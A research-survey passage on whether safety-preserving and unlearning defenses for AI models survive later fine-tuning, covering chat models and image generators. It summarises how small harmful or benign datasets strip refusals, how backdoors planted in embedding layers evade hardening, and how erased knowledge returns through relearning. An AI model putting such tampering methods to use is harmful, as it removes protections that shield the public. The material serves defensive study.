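# Do defenses that keep models safe through updates work beyond chat models?

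## What is a model-update defense, and what would count as transfer?

A model-update defense is a technique meant to keep an AI model safe while someone changes it, or to make the model safer by changing it. A model update is any change to a trained model's weights after its first release or deployment. For example, a hospital might train a chat model further on its own discharge letters, or a photo service might remove the influence of one customer's pictures from its face recognizer. Such updates are routine, and some remove behavior that the original developer trained into the model, such as refusing to help with a crime.

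Most of the defenses come from two research fields. One studies how to train a chat model further without losing its safety behavior. The other, machine unlearning, got its name in 2015, and much of its early motivation came from European privacy law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Early unlearning methods were for classifiers and other systems with a short list of possible answers. Researchers have since applied techniques from both fields to other kinds of model, but it is hard to judge whether a technique transfers because "transfer" can mean at least three things.

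### Weights, fine-tuning and safety training

A neural network uses a very long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. To set the weights, a training algorithm runs examples through the network, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and uses the gradient of the loss to shift each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each example changes many weights, which many other examples also change, so no single weight holds "refuse this" or "this customer's photo". *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that, as a result, nobody can find and delete a piece of information in a model the way they could delete a row in a database.

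A language model first goes through pretraining on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller, more specific dataset. It can adjust every weight, which is expensive, or it can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added set. For a weight matrix W, the model then runs on

W' = W + γBA

where A and B are two thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. Only A and B change during training. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable numbers than full fine-tuning. The saving does not make the update a gentle one. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments by an AI company, found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized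 datasets. And although W itself survives untouched, the model's answers come from W'.

Safety training is also fine-tuning. A developer trains the pretrained model on examples of good answers, including refusals, and then usually on people's preferences between pairs of answers. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the result as a kind of routing. The model already has internal representations of harmful content from pretraining, and safety training connects them to refusals when they might otherwise have led to helpful answers. On this account, those representations stay in the model, and their connection to refusals protects the public.

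### Why new data can undo old behavior

Fine-tuning lowers the loss on the new data, and in plain fine-tuning that loss has no term for preserving old behavior. If the new data contain no harmful requests, a model can stop refusing such requests without raising the loss.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model made by Meta, refused a request for instructions for robbing a bank. After a short round of LoRA training on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, the model began to lay out a plan. After the same amount of training on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, it still refused. This was benign fine-tuning, because neither dataset is harmful and nobody meant to weaken safety. In harmful fine-tuning, the data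 include harmful examples, usually because someone wants to restore the behavior that safety training suppressed.

The same researchers made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of them, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out, rose by ten percentage points or more. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% after LoRA training on general instruction data, and to between 53.5% and 84.4% after training all the weights on such data. Training on math and medical questions did little damage, except that GSM8K, a set of math problems, weakened refusals in OLMo-2-13B.

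Cao and colleagues tested whether these models had forgotten which requests are harmful. They built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions. But in the models with weakened refusals, the original probes missed a median of 39% of harmful requests a few steps later, at the last position before the answer begins, compared with at most 3% at the last word of the request. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it, and the researchers make no causal claim. The probes also did worse on requests from sources they had not seen.

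Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different method. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples raised the attack success rate against aligned models from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a science quiz fell by only about 10%. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the attack success rate without changing the weights. Neither remedy would do much if the model no longer had any knowledge of what is harmful. Their experiments also went beyond probing by copying internal states between the original and fine-tuned models, and found that the last layers control whether the model refuses or complies.

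Researchers agree less about what triggers the damage. Guo and colleagues compared the training examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety, those that conflicted least and a random selection, and all three broke safety to a comparable degree. This is evidence against an older explanation, which blames a minority of conflicting examples that a provider could filter out. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory in which the first updates on an unrelated task barely move the weights in the directions that safety depends on, but the curvature of the loss then steers later updates into those directions. If so, passing a safety check early in a training run is weak evidence that the model will be safe at the end.

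### Four places to put a defense

Surveys usually sort the defenses by when they act, which is also a way of sorting them by who has to cooperate.

**Before release.** The developer hardens the model without knowing what data it will later be trained on. Robust alignment does this by making safety training more demanding. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, Vaccine, which searches during safety training for the small disturbance of the model's internal representations that does most harm to its safe answers, and trains the model to answer safely despite it. Immunization alters the model so that later fine-tuning toward something harmful works poorly. RepNoise, for example, pushes the internal activations for harmful text toward random noise, which leaves later training little to build on. *Safer Content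 or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) notes that acting this early is commercially attractive because the provider controls this part of the process and customers can fine-tune as before. For a model that anyone can download, this is the only one of these points at which the developer is certain to be involved.

**During fine-tuning**, whoever runs the training limits how it can change the model. *Antibody* (2026) describes SafeInstr as mixing safety examples into the customer's data, so that the loss rises if the model stops refusing harmful requests. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing these defenses, lists other methods that add a separate safety term to the loss, restrict the gradient, or freeze some of the layers.

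In defenses applied **after fine-tuning**, the provider repairs the fine-tuned model. The simplest repair is a short extra round of training on harmful requests paired with refusals. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) thought providers would rarely repeat safety training for every customer, because it costs too much and may damage the skill the customer paid for. The recovery that Guo and colleagues got from a handful of examples weakens the objection about cost, but not the one about damaging the skill.

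In **unlearning**, the developer updates a trained model so that chosen data, knowledge or behavior no longer influences it. Unlike in the other three families, the update is the remedy rather than the threat. The photo service with the departing customer is an example. Removing a subject or style from an image generator is usually called concept erasure.

Huang and colleagues set two conditions for a defense against harmful fine-tuning. The model must stay low in harmfulness after the customer's training (resistance), and it must learn the customer's task about as well as it would have without the defense (stability). The second condition matters because a model that refuses everything would meet the first. Researchers disagree about how well the methods meet these conditions, even in chat models. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports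 that there is not yet a reliable way to certify that an aligned model remains aligned after local fine-tuning, and advises rerunning a fixed set of safety tests after every update.

### What unlearning promises, exactly

Unlearning does have a formal standard. *ERASE* (Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter, 2026), a benchmark for recommender systems, states it as below, with the notation slightly simplified here.

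- D is the full training set. F, the forget set, is the part of D whose influence should go. R, the retain set, is everything else in D.
- A is the training procedure. A(D) is the model that results from training on everything, and A(R) is the retrained model, trained from scratch without the forget set.
- U is the unlearning procedure. It starts from A(D), F and R and produces the unlearned model U(A(D), F, R).
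- T is any collection of possible models, for instance all those that label a certain photo "cat". The symbol ∈ means "belongs to".
- Pr is probability. It enters because training is partly random: the same data with different starting weights, or in a different order, give a slightly different model each time.

U achieves *exact unlearning* if, for every collection T,

Pr(U(A(D), F, R) ∈ T) = Pr(A(R) ∈ T)

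The equation means that unlearning is as likely as retraining to produce any particular model. It compares the two procedures over many hypothetical runs and does not require one unlearned model to match one retrained model exactly, since even two retrained models would differ.

Retraining from scratch meets this standard by definition, at a price that is often prohibitive for a large model. Hence the relaxed version. U achieves *(ε, δ)-unlearning* if, for every T, both of these hold:

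Pr(A(R) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · Pr(U(A(D), F, R) ∈ T) + δ

Pr(U(A(D), F, R) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(R) ∈ T) + δ

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) are numbers, zero or larger, that limit how much the procedures may differ. The form comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one person. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) describes ε as a limit on how much anyone can extract about an individual, and δ as an allowance for the chance that this limit fails. When both are zero, the two inequalities become the equation for exact unlearning.

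The strength of an "(ε, δ)-unlearning" guarantee depends on the values of ε and δ. Suppose 20% of retrained models would fall in T. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, between about 17% and 23% of unlearned models may do so. With ε = 3 and the same δ, the share can be anywhere from about 1% to about 96%, so the guarantee rules out very little.

The guarantees also have conditions that affect whether a method transfers. Bogen and colleagues note that the proofs rest on particular mathematical assumptions and that nearly all of these methods were made for classifiers and similar models. The more efficient methods of exact unlearning typically require the developer to have organized the original training around later deletion, which nobody can do for a large language model that already exists.

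### Removing data and removing behavior

Unlearning data doesn't necessarily change what a model does. If a classifier was trained on thousands of cat photos and ten are deleted, a model retrained without those ten will still recognize the cats in them, because it was trained on many others. A correctly unlearned model should recognize them too. Its answers should change only for unusual examples. For instance, if one deleted photo showed a cat labeled "chair", the model would have had to memorize that label, and it should stop answering "chair" after unlearning.

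Many people who want unlearning want behavior removal, which makes a model stop doing something. For example, they want an image generator that no longer draws Spiderman, or a chat model that gives no help with biological weapons. Data removal makes a model behave as if it had never trained on certain examples. Bogen and colleagues show that neither achieves the other. A developer can delete every training document that contains a certain phone number, and the model may still produce the number because it learned from other documents what phone numbers look like. A filter that blocks the number in the model's output does not remove the number's trace from the weights.

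Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, propose separate names for the two goals. "Untraining" would mean removing specific examples, and "unlearning" would mean removing the whole behavior those examples represent. They judge unlearning against a model that never trained on any instance of the behavior, including instances missing from the forget set. The difference shows up in experiments they cite on corrupted training data, where methods built to remove data worked when the forget set held all the corrupted examples but failed badly when it held only some.

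Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want a stricter rule under which "machine unlearning" means only data removal judged against retraining, and other methods go by names such as suppression, editing or alignment. They argue that someone has to decide where an unwanted behavior begins and ends. For example, whether a model that should not help build bombs must also lose the relevant chemistry is a policy question that cannot be settled by a forget set.

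The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Triantafillou and colleagues concede that in practice it may be impossible to list every example of a behavior, and that researchers working on large language models often have no control over the training data at all. Without that list, evaluators have no retrained model to compare with, so they ask questions and count bad answers instead. A model can do well on such a count even if it still contains the knowledge or behavior. Yoon and colleagues point to studies in which a little further fine-tuning exposed knowledge that had supposedly been removed. This return of erased knowledge or behavior after more training is called relearning. It connects the two research fields because an unlearned model will also be updated after release.

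### The kinds of model

Chat models take in text and reply in text, and the safety behavior to preserve is mostly refusal. Image classifiers assign each picture one of a fixed list of labels, so changes in their behavior are easy to see and count. Image generators make pictures from written descriptions, and the concern is what they can be made to draw. Multimodal models handle more than one kind of data. A vision-language model, for example, takes images and text and answers in text, and some robots run on similar models that output movements. Recommender systems use records of past clicks and purchases to rank songs, films or groceries for each user, and they regularly receive deletion requests. Language agents are language models that use tools, such as a browser or a code interpreter, over several steps, so the harm may come from an action rather than from anything they write.

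### Three things "transfer" can mean

The claim that a defense, or the problem it addresses, "transfers" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

**The same failure appears in another domain.** A developer might train an image generator never to draw nudity, then find that it draws nudes on request after a furniture shop fine-tunes it on 500 pictures of lamps. Showing that this failure, known from chat models, also occurs in an image generator requires comparing the model's behavior before and after fine-tuning, and preferably repeating the test with a few other harmless datasets in case the effect is specific to lamp pictures. The comparison wouldn't show whether any defense works, because none was tried. It also wouldn't show that the cause is the same. The generator might fail through a different mechanism from the broken routing in chat models,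 and a repair designed for that routing would then not work.

**A method moved to another domain still works.** Suppose a warehouse company fine-tunes its robots' control model on a new floor plan and borrows the method of mixing safety examples into the training data, using recordings in which the robot halts for a person in the aisle. The method transfers only if these robots still halt afterwards and a second set, fine-tuned on the same floor plan without the recordings, halts less often. If both sets halt equally often, there was no loss of safety for the method to prevent. The protected robots must also still find the shelves, which is Huang and colleagues' stability condition applied to robots. Finally, success must be measured the same way in both domains. If a method was first judged by how well it matched a retrained classifier, and is then judged in an image generator by whether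 it reduces forbidden pictures, the first test measured data removal and the second measures behavior removal, so the first result gives little support to the second.

**Protection for one kind of input covers another kind in the same model.** A vision-language model might have had safety training only on typed requests. It refuses a typed request for help forging a prescription but complies when a user submits a photo of the same request written by hand. The domain and method are the same, but the protection didn't carry over to the photo. The test is to present the same harmful requests in each form the model accepts and compare the refusal rates. This requires first checking that the model can read the handwriting, since otherwise it may seem safe only because it can't understand the request.

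## How well do these defenses hold in chat models?

Researchers designed most safety-preserving methods for chat models, so results there are the baseline for every other kind of model. If a method fails in chat models, its failure in an image generator or a robot is little evidence that the new domain caused it. Several methods do well in their inventors' experiments, but most do worse when someone else picks the training settings, the attack or the test.

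### Refusals and the first few words

The problem became widely known in 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. More surprisingly, fine-tuning on benign instruction datasets such as Alpaca also weakened refusals, though less.

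In 2024 Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. A chat model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and bases each token on the request and on what it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer y to a request x is therefore a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

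The researchers compared safety-trained chat models with their pretrained versions at each token of harmful answers. The two differed greatly at the first few tokens and very little after that, so safety training had mostly changed how the models begin their answers.

That is enough to produce a refusal, because an answer that opens with "I cannot" nearly always continues as one. Even a pretrained model with no safety training tends to finish a refusal if given the opening. But if the first words are compliant, the model tends to keep complying, because safety training has little effect on the later tokens.

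When the team fine-tuned a safety-trained model on harmful examples, its predictions changed most at the first few tokens, where its safety was weakest. Harmless data can have a similar but milder effect, because the answers in a dataset like Alpaca go straight to the substance and teach the model to begin that way. To test this explanation, the team trained models to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. Separately, they used a fine-tuning loss that keeps the model's predictions for the first few tokens close to the original model's. Both changes made safety more robust.

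This account fits the later finding that Cao and colleagues' probes work less well just where the model generates its first word. It also fits the effect of Guo and colleagues' fixed refusal phrase, but that phrase only halved the attack success rate, so something besides the opening words must also matter.

### SafeGrad: correcting the gradient during fine-tuning

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEGRAD*, designed their method for companies that fine-tune a model on a customer's data and then host the result. The company keeps a small trusted set of harmful requests. At each training step it computes one gradient for the customer's task, g_user, and another for safe behavior on the trusted requests, g_align. If the dot product of the two is negative, a step that helps the task would harm safety. SafeGrad then removes the conflicting part of the task gradient:

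g′_user = g_user − (g_user · g_align / ‖g_align‖²) g_align

Suppose a model had only two weights, with g_user = (3, −1) and g_align = (0, 2). The dot product is −2, so the gradients conflict, and the conflict is over the second weight. The formula subtracts (−2/4) · (0, 2) = (0, −1) and leaves g′_user = (3, 0). The customer's data can still change the first weight but no longer pushes the second in the unsafe direction. If there is no conflict, g_user stays as it was. The weights θ then move by

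θ ← θ − η (g′_user + ρ g_align)

where η is the step size and ρ sets how much safety counts.

The safety gradient comes from an unusual loss. Most methods train the model to produce a particular refusal. SafeGrad compares the model's predictions P on each trusted request x with the predictions P₀ of the original model, and averages the difference:

L_align = average over x of D_KL(P₀(· | x) ‖ P(· | x))

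D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of predictions agree and grows as they differ more. This loss covers every token the original model might have chosen, so each example carries more information. The harmful score is the share of the model's answers to harmful requests that a classifier flags as unsafe. With ten trusted examples, it was 4.6%, compared with 31.5% for ordinary refusal training.

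In the main experiment, on Google's Gemma 3 4B, harmful examples made up between 5% and 25% of the customer's data. As that share increased, the harmful score rose from 3.1% to 37.5% with SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the customer's data, and from 13.1% to 44.5% with Lisa, which alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data. With SafeGrad, the score stayed between 3.3% and 4.4%. SafeGrad averaged 93.7% accuracy on the customer's task, compared with 94.3% for undefended fine-tuning, and used nearly four times as much computing (measured as memory multiplied by time).

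These are strong results against harmful fine-tuning. The method has less gradient conflict to correct in benign fine-tuning, the case that Qi's team made famous. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.02 between the two gradients on purely harmless data, and only a negative value would mean conflict. The projection would therefore seldom act, yet Guo and colleagues showed that harmless data can damage safety even where the conflict is weakest. Any protection would have to come from the added safety loss, and the published comparisons, which begin at 5% harmful data, don't show whether that would be enough.

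### Antidote: pruning after fine-tuning

Antidote deletes weights from the model after the customer has fine-tuned it, without changing the training itself. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) responds to a weakness in earlier defenses, which worked only if the fine-tuning was gentle. Lisa, one of those defenses, was tested on GSM8K, a dataset of school math problems. At the lowest learning rate (the size of each training step), the harmful score was 52.3%, but the model solved only 4% of the problems. At the highest rate, it solved 24.7%, but the harmful score was 77.3%.

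Antidote first scores each weight w_j by its size and by the strength of the signal X_j that reaches it, averaged over a set of harmful requests with harmful answers:

h_j = average of |w_j| · ‖X_j‖₂

It then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. If m is a mask with a 1 for each of these weights and a 0 for every other, the repaired weights are

w̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ ŵ

where ŵ stands for the fine-tuned weights and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry. By default the mask covers 20% of the weights. The whole repair takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on how the fine-tuning was done.

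Antidote modestly reduced the average harmful score, from 73.5% to 60.9%, over datasets with between zero and 50% harmful examples, while accuracy on the customer's task fell from 95.0% to 93.1%. The model was still not safe, since it answered about three in five harmful requests unsafely. Antidote didn't help after fine-tuning on clean data (the harmful score was 52.3% without it and 52.9% with it), but that may be because clean training did no damage for it to repair. The harmful score was also about 53% when the learning rate was too low to teach the model much, so the model had probably been unsafe about half the time from the start.

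It is also doubtful that the gain comes from removing weights specifically responsible for harmful output, which the scores are meant to find. When Huang and colleagues computed the scores from harmless data, the average harmful score was 68.5%, only about one point worse than with harmful data. Most of the effect seems to come from removing weights that matter for text in general. This would also explain why heavier pruning lowers task accuracy. With 25% of the weights pruned, the harmful score was 57.0%, but task accuracy had dropped to 80.1%.

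### NPO, RMU and ILU: unlearning that later training can undo

In unlearning for language models, developers usually minimize a loss with two parts:

ℓ_u(θ) = ℓ_f(θ; F) + γ ℓ_r(θ; R)

The first part pushes the model away from the forget set F, the second preserves its performance on the retain set R, and γ balances them. Two common methods differ in the first part. Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the forget set's answers less likely:

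ℓ_NPO = average over (x, y) in F of −(2/β) log σ(−β log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)])

Here π_ref is the original model, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is high while the model is about as likely as the original to give the answer y, and flattens out once y has become much less likely. Without this flattening, training in reverse tends to wreck the model.

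Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activations M_θ(x):

ℓ_RMU = average over x in F of ‖M_θ(x) − c · u‖²

It pulls the activations for forget-set text toward a random vector u, scaled by a constant c, so that later layers receive something close to noise.

The usual test for both methods is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied NPO and RMU to Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, then fine-tuned the resulting models on unrelated tasks such as GSM8K and AG News (sorting news articles by topic). The table gives accuracy on the biology questions. Lower accuracy means better forgetting, and guessing would score about 25%. The fine-tuning figures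 are averages over three points in training.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | GSM8K | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 63% | 64% |
| RMU | 32% | 59% | 58% |
| RMU + ILU | 32% | 36% | 33% |
| NPO | 48% | 53% | 52% |
| NPO + ILU | 44% | 43% | 43% |

RMU lost most of its effect after further training on math problems and news stories, even though neither teaches hazardous biology. NPO lost less of its effect, but it had removed less of the hazardous knowledge to begin with.

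ILU, short for invariant LLM unlearning, is the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose. It adds a penalty to either method's loss:

ℓ_u(θ) + λ ‖∇_w ℓ(w ∘ θ; D)‖², evaluated at w = 1

D is a fine-tuning dataset unrelated to the forget set, here GSM8K, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number w is a hypothetical multiplier on the model's output. The gradient of the loss on D with respect to w measures how quickly that loss would change if the output were scaled slightly. When this gradient is small, training on D would do little to change the output's scale, and the hope is that later training will then disturb the unlearning less. The penalty checks only one of the billions of directions in which the model can change, so it can't guarantee that the unlearning will last, and the case for it rests on experiments.

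The experimental results are encouraging. Training with ILU used only GSM8K, but the unlearning also held up when the model was fine-tuned on AG News and four other tasks. Fine-tuning moved the NPO model's weights partly back along the direction of unlearning (a cosine of −0.41), while it moved the ILU model's weights almost at right angles to that direction (0.09).

ILU does less well when the later training includes part of the forget set. After a short round of this relearning, the RMU model was back at 64% on the biology questions, compared with 46% for ILU and 40% for a rival method based on sharpness-aware minimization, which seeks weights where small changes do little harm. Wang and colleagues point out that the rival was built with relearning in mind. Neither method is clearly the better choice for a developer who doesn't know what kind of training will follow.

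Even the ranking of NPO and RMU is unsettled. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027), which shares some authors with the earlier study, compared twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On the multiple-choice test, RMU held up better than NPO under unrelated fine-tuning, the opposite of the result on Zephyr. The two studies used different base models and different lengths of later training. The new study trained for a fixed 250 steps, while the earlier one continued until performance on the new task stopped improving. If a change of chat model can reverse the ranking, a different ranking in an image generator would not be good evidence of anything specific to images.

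### Tests by other researchers

The results so far come mostly from the inventors of each method. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests defenses from many groups against the same attacks. It builds on an earlier toolkit, SafeTuneBed, and covers 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. The team applied nine kinds of tampering to each model, from benign fine-tuning to training on purely harmful data. They searched through 40 training configurations for each combination of model and attack, whereas earlier studies had often tried only one.

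StrongREJECT scored the tampered models' answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Each pairing's score is its most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. SR_max is a model's worst result under any of the nine kinds of tampering, and SR_mal-avg is its average under the malicious ones.

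SR_max was above 0.74 for all 21 models. Among them were five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had hardened with different defenses, and the hardening bought very little:

- TAR, an immunization method, did best on worst-case harm, with an SR_max 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But its MMLU-Pro score was about 0.18 before any tampering, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.
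- CRL, which trains the model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless text apart, kept its abilities. It was somewhat safer after benign fine-tuning (0.26 on average, against 0.35) but no safer on average after malicious tampering (0.85 for both).
- ReFAT, representation rerouting and LAT generally failed to reduce harm after tampering.

In a separate experiment, Hossain and colleagues applied seven defenses themselves to three base models. Four of the defenses left SR_mal-avg within 0.04 of the undefended model's value on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Two others ruined the Llama models' general abilities and still left SR_mal-avg at 0.70 or higher. TAR helped slightly on only one of the three models.

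This is a hard test, and perhaps not the one the inventors had in mind. Several of these defenses were meant for a fine-tuning service where a customer slips a few harmful examples into the training data. When the researchers limited the attack to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data, and tuned the defenses for it, the Booster defense cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, it cut harmfulness only from 0.56 to 0.41. So some pre-release defenses work against weak attacks on some models, but a developer who releases the weights can't count on the attack being weak. TamperBench's results don't cover SafeGrad or Antidote, which need the provider's cooperation, or unlearning methods like ILU.

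In 2026, Li and colleagues tested Antidote in experiments that paired attacks from one phase of a model's lifecycle with defenses from another. All the attacks planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behavior. On an instruction-trained Llama model with three billion weights, Antidote cut the trigger's success rate from 84% to 44%. On the base version of the same model, which had no safety training, the trigger's success rate rose from 64% to 98%, and compliance with harmful requests that lacked the trigger rose from 4% to 88%. Antidote didn't help on the other three models.

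Safe LoRA, which pulls the fine-tuned weights back toward the direction in which safety training moved them, reduced the same backdoor on four of the five models but usually left most of it in place. Against a backdoor hidden in a different set of layers, the reduction was at most four percentage points. Defenses applied before release did worst. The researchers hardened three models with each of three such defenses, including Vaccine and RepNoise, and then planted a backdoor in the layer that turns words into numbers. The backdoor worked every time in eight of the nine combinations of model and defense, and 98% of the time in the ninth. None of the three defenses had been designed to cover that layer.

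The models in this study had between one and four billion weights, and some results rest on only 50 prompts. A backdoor also differs from an ordinary loss of refusals, so a defense's failure against one is weak evidence that it would fail against the other. The experiments do show how much each defense depends on where the damage is and on whether the model had safety training in the first place.

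In the same study, one pass of ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples raised the share of harmful requests that the three-billion-weight Llama model refused from 82% to 95%. With SaLoRA, a defense that keeps LoRA's changes away from directions that matter for safety, the model refused 99%. Since refusals rose even without the defense, the 99% doesn't show that SaLoRA prevents a loss of safety. When 5% of the training data was harmful, the attack success rate was 96% without SaLoRA and 84% with it.

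### What the scores measure

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from their tests. Multiple-choice tests record which option a model picks, and a model can pick the wrong one because it lacks the knowledge, because its preferences among the options have shifted, or because it can no longer write sensibly. In an example from Fan and colleagues, the NPO and RMU models choose the same wrong option, but when asked to answer in their own words, the NPO model repeats a meaningless string and the RMU model produces a garbled sentence.

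They therefore had the models write free answers and measured how often the text implied the correct one. The original model's rate was 70%. RMU's was 16%, even though its multiple-choice accuracy was close to guessing, so the usual test had overstated how much knowledge RMU had removed. NPO's rate was only 2% because its answers were often broken, and it also lost far more ability than RMU on open-ended tasks such as following instructions. Other methods had higher rates, up to 38% for one called ELM.

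In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) added a harder version of the WMDP test with adversarial questioning. Methods with nearly identical forgetting scores differed widely in how much knowledge the researchers could still recover. The researchers also asked safe, expert-level questions close to the removed subject and found damage that a broad test of general knowledge had largely missed.

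Safety scores for fine-tuned models have a related flaw, because a loss of ability can look like a loss of safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models on harmless tasks and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions often replied with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, Meta's widely used safety classifier, flagged many of those replies as unsafe, even though a reply such as "B" gives no harmful help.

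The results also depended on when during fine-tuning the researchers measured safety and which measure they used. Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two passes through the data and then fell, and by the end the two models with eight billion weights were about as safe as before fine-tuning. Results from a classifier for harmful content and another for refusals didn't always match, since a model can respond to a dangerous request without refusing or helping.

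TamperBench deals with part of this by discarding tampered models that have lost too much ability. In one example, when the researchers dropped that rule, the version of Qwen3-8B rated most harmful scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, and might have been of little use to a criminal.

The problem is more likely to affect SafeGrad's scores. Its main experiments fine-tune models on movie-review sentiment, a task with very short answers, and use Llama Guard as the judge. The gap between SafeGrad and its rivals is probably not an artifact, because it is large, the training data also contained full-length harmful answers, and the paper's sample replies are coherent. But smaller differences, such as Antidote's one-point advantage from using harmful data to score the weights, could easily disappear with another judge.

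## Do safety edits to image generators survive later fine-tuning?

Safety edits to image generators often don't survive later fine-tuning. People commonly fine-tune these models to draw in a house style or show a particular pair of sneakers. Several teams have found that after a developer removes nudity or an artist's style from a model, training on pictures that contain neither can bring it back. How much returns depends on the erasure method, what the developer erased, and which weights each round of training changed. In chat models, much of the safety behavior lies in the first few words of an answer. Image generators don't output words, so their safety edits probably fail for a different reason.

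### How a diffusion model draws, and where erasure intervenes

Most of the experiments use versions of Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model. It is a diffusion model, which means that it learns to draw by learning to remove noise. During training, an algorithm takes a picture x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The step number t runs from 1 to some maximum, and ᾱ_t is a fixed number that shrinks as t grows, so that the picture is almost pure noise by the last step. A network ε_θ receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption c, and learns to predict the noise by minimizing

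L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

To draw something new, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. It makes two predictions each time, one with the caption and one without (∅), and exaggerates the difference between them by a factor β so that the picture follows the caption more closely:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + β [ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)]

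A separate text encoder turns the caption's words into lists of numbers, and cross-attention layers inside the network then let each part of the picture draw on the words most relevant to it. A developer who wants to erase a concept can therefore change the encoded words, the cross-attention layers, or the network's other weights, which hold much of the model's visual knowledge.

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) trains the model to steer away from a concept. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give its training target as

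ε_target = ε_θ*(x_t, t, ∅) − η [ε_θ*(x_t, t, c_f) − ε_θ*(x_t, t, ∅)]

where θ* is a frozen copy of the model, c_f is the forbidden caption and η sets the strength. This is the guidance formula with the sign reversed. If one number in the prediction is 2 without a caption and 5 with "Van Gogh", then with η = 1 the new target for "Van Gogh" is 2 − 3 = −1. One variant, ESD-X, changes only the cross-attention layers, and another, ESD-U, changes everything else in the network.

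UCE calculates new cross-attention weights directly, without step-by-step training, so that the model ignores the forbidden words and treats other words as before. SalUn, designed for both image classifiers and image generators, first finds the weights that the forget set affects most. It then fine-tunes only those weights so that the model responds to the forbidden caption as if it named something else.

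All three remove behavior, and tests of them usually count how often the concept still appears in the pictures.

### Fine-tuning on Pokémon

In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether the problem Qi's team had found in chat models also occurs in image generators. They used ESD to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4, then fine-tuned the model on Pokémon pictures, which show no people. They did each step either by changing all the weights or by using LoRA.

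| Erasure, then fine-tuning | Unsafe images before | Unsafe images after | Images with nudity before | Images with nudity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, then all weights | 9.20% | 13.60% | 1.80% | 2.88% |
| All weights, then LoRA | 9.20% | 8.92% | 1.80% | 2.28% |
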